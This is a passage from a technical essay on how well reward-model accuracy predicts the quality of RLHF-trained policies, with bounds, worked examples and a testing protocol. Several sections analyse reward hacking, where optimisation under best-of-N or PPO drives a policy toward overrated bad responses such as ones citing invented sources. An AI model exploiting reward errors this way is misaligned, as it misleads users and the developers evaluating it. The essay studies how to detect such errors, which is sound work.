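Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviours, so their experiments don't show how often such failures occur naturally. The experiments do show that a model can improve on one set of instructions and fail completely on another that differs only by a label. Sampling the test instructions from the reinforcement learning set protects against such a surprise during training, but not when users later send new kinds of request.

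### The domain-adaptation bound

Developers who cannot label the target instructions have to infer accuracy there from accuracy on the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do on the target. To apply it to reward models, let one input be an instruction with two responses, and let the error $\epsilon$ be one minus pairwise accuracy. For any model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible models,

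$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')\big].$$

In words, the target error is at most the source error, plus a term for how different the inputs are, plus the combined error of the best single model for both domains. $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of source and target inputs. The divergence between them is

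$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{D_S}[h\neq h'] - \Pr_{D_T}[h\neq h']\Big|.$$

Half the divergence is the largest difference, across all pairs of models, between how often the two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. If two reward models agree on every source pair but disagree on 40% of target pairs, half the divergence is at least 0.4. These two models have the same source score, so the developer cannot use that score to tell which one will be right on the disputed 40%.

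The joint error $\lambda$ accounts for conflicts between the source and target labels. Suppose both groups of annotators label the same pairs of answers, but the source annotators always prefer the shorter answer and the target annotators always prefer the longer one. The divergence is zero because the inputs are identical, yet a reward model with 100% accuracy on the source labels has 0% accuracy on the target labels. Any model that agrees with one group on a pair disagrees with the other, so $\lambda$ is 1.

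A source score supplies only the first of the three terms. Estimating the other two requires unlabelled target examples for the divergence and target labels for the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues say that when the joint error is large, there is no hope of finding a good target model by training on the source alone. They argue that the other two terms become informative when the joint error is small, which is the case that matters most for their purposes.

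The joint error $\lambda$ is probably never small for preference data. InstructGPT's agreement rate roughly implies that single labels are right 84% of the time. If so, even a perfect reward model has an error of 0.16 on each domain, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.32. For a reward model with 70% accuracy on the source, the bound then guarantees only that the target error is at most 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62, even if the two domains are identical. That is worse than the 0.50 expected from random guessing. The bound is therefore more useful for listing what a developer needs to know than for predicting accuracy.

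### Whether the labels express the intended standard

High accuracy shows that the reward model can predict labels from a particular source, such as site votes, GPT-4's ratings or a contractor's reading of the guidelines. Malik and colleagues note that preference labels include subjective judgements about what a model should aim for, which is one reason they built RewardBench 2 mostly around answers that are correct or incorrect.

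Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear in what sense a true numerical reward exists. Comparisons can establish that one cover letter is better than another, but not that it is better by 3 points. A test on pairs therefore can't verify the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores, even though PPO depends on them.

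The best reply is to drop the idea of a true reward and define success as a win rate with a chosen judge, as Sriraman and Block do. The labels then only have to come from that judge. This works well for rankings but leaves the size of the gaps unverified. The developer can have the people who will judge the final policy relabel a few hundred test pairs under the final guidelines. InstructGPT's labelling priorities changed between training and the final evaluation, and relabelled pairs would have shown how much that mattered.

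### Whether average accuracy is the right statistic

Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes harm the trained policy more than others. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how good a policy becomes if it fully optimises the usual objective with a KL penalty, using a reward model that is wrong about part of the quality range. They find that mistakes among the best responses cause most of the loss in policy quality.

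Under their formula, two reward models with the same accuracy can produce policies of different quality. If the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward model raises the average from 0.5 to 0.90. Suppose one flawed reward model ranks the bottom half of responses in reverse order and everything else correctly, and another does the same to the top half. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%, because a random pair falls entirely within the reversed half a quarter of the time. The policy trained with the first still reaches an average of 0.90, but the policy trained with the second reaches only 0.60.

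The formula assumes that a response's score depends only on its true quality, which excludes the common error of scoring the longer of two equally good answers higher. The general point holds without this assumption because the optimal policy under a KL penalty always gives exponentially more weight to high scores.

A reward model's accuracy can be only weakly related to how much a policy improves when trained with it, even when accuracy is measured on the right instructions with the right labels. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a policy gradient method related to PPO. They measured the reward models' accuracy on the UltraFeedback prompts used for training, and one "gold" reward model both supplied the labels and scored the final policies. The rank correlation between accuracy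 and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

They also tried to improve the statistic. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's current average, because training makes such responses less probable anyway. It usually predicted the result better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to write the responses did not help consistently.

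Accuracy can still identify very bad reward models, as the PPO runs with RewardBench 2 showed, and best-of-N needs only a correct ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-N with any policy. But the proof requires a perfect ranking, and 98% accuracy can be far from good enough.

Averaging over subjects hides differences too. The best model in RewardBench 2's results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1% overall, but 98.4% on staying on topic and 66.3% on precise instructions. QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7% but scored only 37.2% on precise instructions, where random scoring would get 25%. For a developer whose users often set word limits or formats, the score on precise instructions matters more than the average.

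### Whether the responses are the right ones

Most test pairs contain responses from a dataset, and Lu and colleagues' reward model did somewhat worse on pairs of responses that their own policies generated. A developer can remove this difference at the start of training by sampling responses from the starting policy and having people label them.

For best-of-N, a labelled sample of the starting policy's responses stays representative because every candidate comes from that policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the responses come from the model being trained and change as it learns. The labelled sample then represents only the first part of the run. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the target distribution keeps changing, so a small divergence at the first step doesn't guarantee a small one later.

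### Whether optimisation will seek out the errors

A reward model can pass a test and still ruin a policy. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses cite an invented source and are worse than all the others. The reward model gives these responses the highest score but otherwise ranks responses perfectly. A random pair contains exactly one bad response with probability $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 1.98\%$, so the reward model ranks about 98% of pairs correctly.

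Best-of-N picks a bad response whenever at least one of the N samples is bad, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response is truly better than a single random response from the same policy.

| N | Bad response chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 8 | 8% | 82% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% |
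| 256 | 92% | 8% |

The bad responses cancel nearly all the benefit of choosing among 64 samples. With a realistic reward model, their effect on accuracy would be even harder to detect. If the model correctly ranked 70% of the pairs without a bad response, the bad responses would lower its overall accuracy only to 68.6%, a drop within the 2-point margin of error for 2,000 pairs.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Assume that all the other responses get the same score and that the bad type scores $a$ points higher. The policy that maximises the objective then writes a bad response with probability

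$$\frac{0.01\,e^{a/\beta}}{0.01\,e^{a/\beta} + 0.99},$$

which reaches one half when $a = \beta \ln 99 \approx 4.6\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, an advantage of 0.23 points is enough. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.23 means the reward model gives the bad response only a 56% chance of being the preferred one. At 0.5 points, the bad type makes up more than 99% of the output. If the scores of good responses also varied, the policy would move towards the best of those as well, and the bad type would need a larger advantage over the average.

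Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can do badly even when the reward model's average error is low. They measure that error as the mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, on the starting policy's own responses to one instruction, with rewards limited to a fixed range. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4 and any N that is not too small, they construct a case in which best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at least about $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The starting policy in this case produces the good responses reasonably often, but the reward model's errors are on responses that the policy produces so rarely that they turn up only when N is large.

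The theorem establishes only that such cases exist. Huang and colleagues also prove that if the starting policy produces good responses often enough and the developer chooses N well, the shortfall is at most of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. A smaller average error therefore improves the guarantee. In one of their experiments on school mathematics, accuracy first rose and then fell as N increased, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside constructed cases.

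*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome of training with a KL penalty depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are not especially rare, a policy can get a very high average reward by writing a few extremely overrated responses. The policy hardly changes from its starting point, so the penalty is tiny, and its true quality can end up no better than before. If the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

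Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these for 1% of its responses would have raised its average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point, with a very high KL divergence. These findings are reassuring about absurd responses but less so about ordinary bad ones, because the positive result requires errors to be independent of quality. In the example with invented sources, the error has a light tail, since no score is extreme, but it depends on quality because it occurs only on the worst responses.

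There are two good replies to this, and the first is to limit the optimisation. Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as probable as it was under the policy. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen N, it is close to the best possible method for win rate among methods that only sample from a fixed policy and score the results. In the table, an N of about 8 is safe and useful. Sriraman and Block also propose choosing at random among the top-scoring fraction of responses. If this fraction is the top eighth, the bad type stays at about 8% of choices however many samples are drawn. With either method, the developer must decide how strongly to optimise, and pairwise accuracy doesn't show where quality starts to fall.

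The other reply is that many errors never matter. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single instruction, that wrong scores for sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect on policy gradient training over a limited time. How improbable they must be depends heavily on the length of training, and a probability of 1% is too high. Even Lu and colleagues' short PPO runs, with 6,400 responses each, would have included about 64 responses of the bad type at that rate. An error on one response in a million would probably never have come up.

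### What passing and failing a test mean

A good score on a reasonably large sample rules out a large failure on the sampled instructions with the sampled responses. This is useful because large failures do occur. Razin and colleagues' mathematics reward models were at chance on chat and code, and a test with 100 pairs would have been enough to detect this.

A low score can be informative without any assumption about optimisation, but the developer first has to control for the difficulty of the target set. One way is to use the same questions in both sets, as Barzdukas and colleagues did. Another is to compare the reward model with one trained on the target set, as in a transfer matrix. If the reward model scores much lower, the target data contain something useful that it has not learned.

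A reward model that fails the test may still produce a good policy. Some of its errors may be on responses that the policy would never write, or that training would make rarer anyway. In the PPO runs with RewardBench 2, reward models with very different scores sometimes produced policies of nearly equal quality. A failed test is a good reason to look for the cause, or to collect some labels on the target instructions, before paying for a long training run.

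### A stronger test

A developer can test most of the premises directly. The steps below go from the cheapest evidence to the most relevant.

| Step | What the developer does | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate sources | Draws test instructions at random from the reinforcement learning set instead of the preference data | Instructions |
| 2. Near-duplicate removal | Takes out test instructions that closely match training ones | Instructions |
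| 3. Reference model | Trains another reward model on target labels, with the same base model and amount of data | Instructions, with difficulty controlled for |
| 4. Mismatched instructions | Checks that the reward model prefers an answer to the given instruction over a good answer to a related one | Statistic |
| 5. Fresh responses | Has the policy write new responses, which people label under the final evaluation's guidelines | Responses and labels |
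| 6. Breakdown | Reports results by domain and among the highest-scoring responses | Statistic and optimisation |
| 7. Repeated seeds | Repeats the tests with reward models from several training runs | None directly; shows whether the results depend on one run |
| 8. Short training run | Optimises a policy and has an independent judge score it at several points | Optimisation |

If the reinforcement learning set contains many instructions close to the preference data, removing near-duplicates makes the test instructions harder than the ones the policy will train on. It makes sense to report accuracy on both the near-duplicates and the remaining instructions, since a large difference suggests that the reward model relies on having seen similar instructions.

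The reference model is the most expensive part of the first three steps, because it needs enough target labels for training as well as testing. The developer can later add these labels to the final reward model's training data. Without the reference model, the test can measure the drop but not the shortfall.

The test with mismatched instructions could use one of Lu and colleagues' versions of SEAM, which compares the right answer with good answers to 30 related instructions. RewardBench 2 has a similar test, in which the wrong answers are responses to slightly rewritten versions of the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 98.4% on that test, which suggests that some recent reward models do use the instruction, at least when the difference is in topic or task.

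Fresh responses should include pairs from the same policy as well as pairs from different policies, because PPO mostly compares the reward for a policy's response with that policy's average reward. Having two people label each pair would show how often they agree, so the developer can tell the reward model's mistakes from disagreement among labellers.

Checking the highest-scoring responses takes few labels. A developer could sample 64 responses to each of 300 instructions, have the reward model score all 19,200, and pay people to read only the top-scoring response and a random one for each instruction. If the reward model had the flaw in the example, readers would find about 142 bad responses among the 300 top-scoring ones and about 3 among the 300 random ones. If they found none among the top-scoring ones, the developer could be 95% confident that best-of-64 picks a bad response on fewer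 than 1% of such instructions.

Repeating the tests with new seeds is most useful when the runs start from different pretrained models, because reward models from the same pretraining run tend to share errors. Responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly are good candidates for human review.

Best-of-N is a reasonable first check before the short training run because it needs no training and can give results similar to PPO's. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to compare several scoring methods, selecting from up to 2,048 summaries. Summaries selected by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, were worse than those selected by the reward models, and their quality seemed to decline much sooner as N grew. They also found that human judges rated best-of-N and PPO policies similarly at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from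 the starting policy.

It can't replace a PPO run, because it doesn't depend on the size of the score gaps and never produces responses that the starting policy would not write. A developer should also run PPO for a few hundred steps with the planned KL penalty, saving the policy at regular intervals. People, or a model unrelated to the reward model, should rate the saved policies' responses. If the reward rises while these ratings stall or fall, the policy is already exploiting errors in the reward model that matter.

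Even a reward model that passes all eight steps could fail later in a run. The short run tests it only on the policies that run produces, so a longer run, a weaker penalty or a different starting policy requires a new check. The labels can match the final evaluation's guidelines and still not reflect what users want, especially if judges and annotators both prefer confident or detailed answers. None of the steps can test requests that users have not yet thought of. Developers can look for failures on those requests only after release, by having people regularly rate a sample of real conversations.
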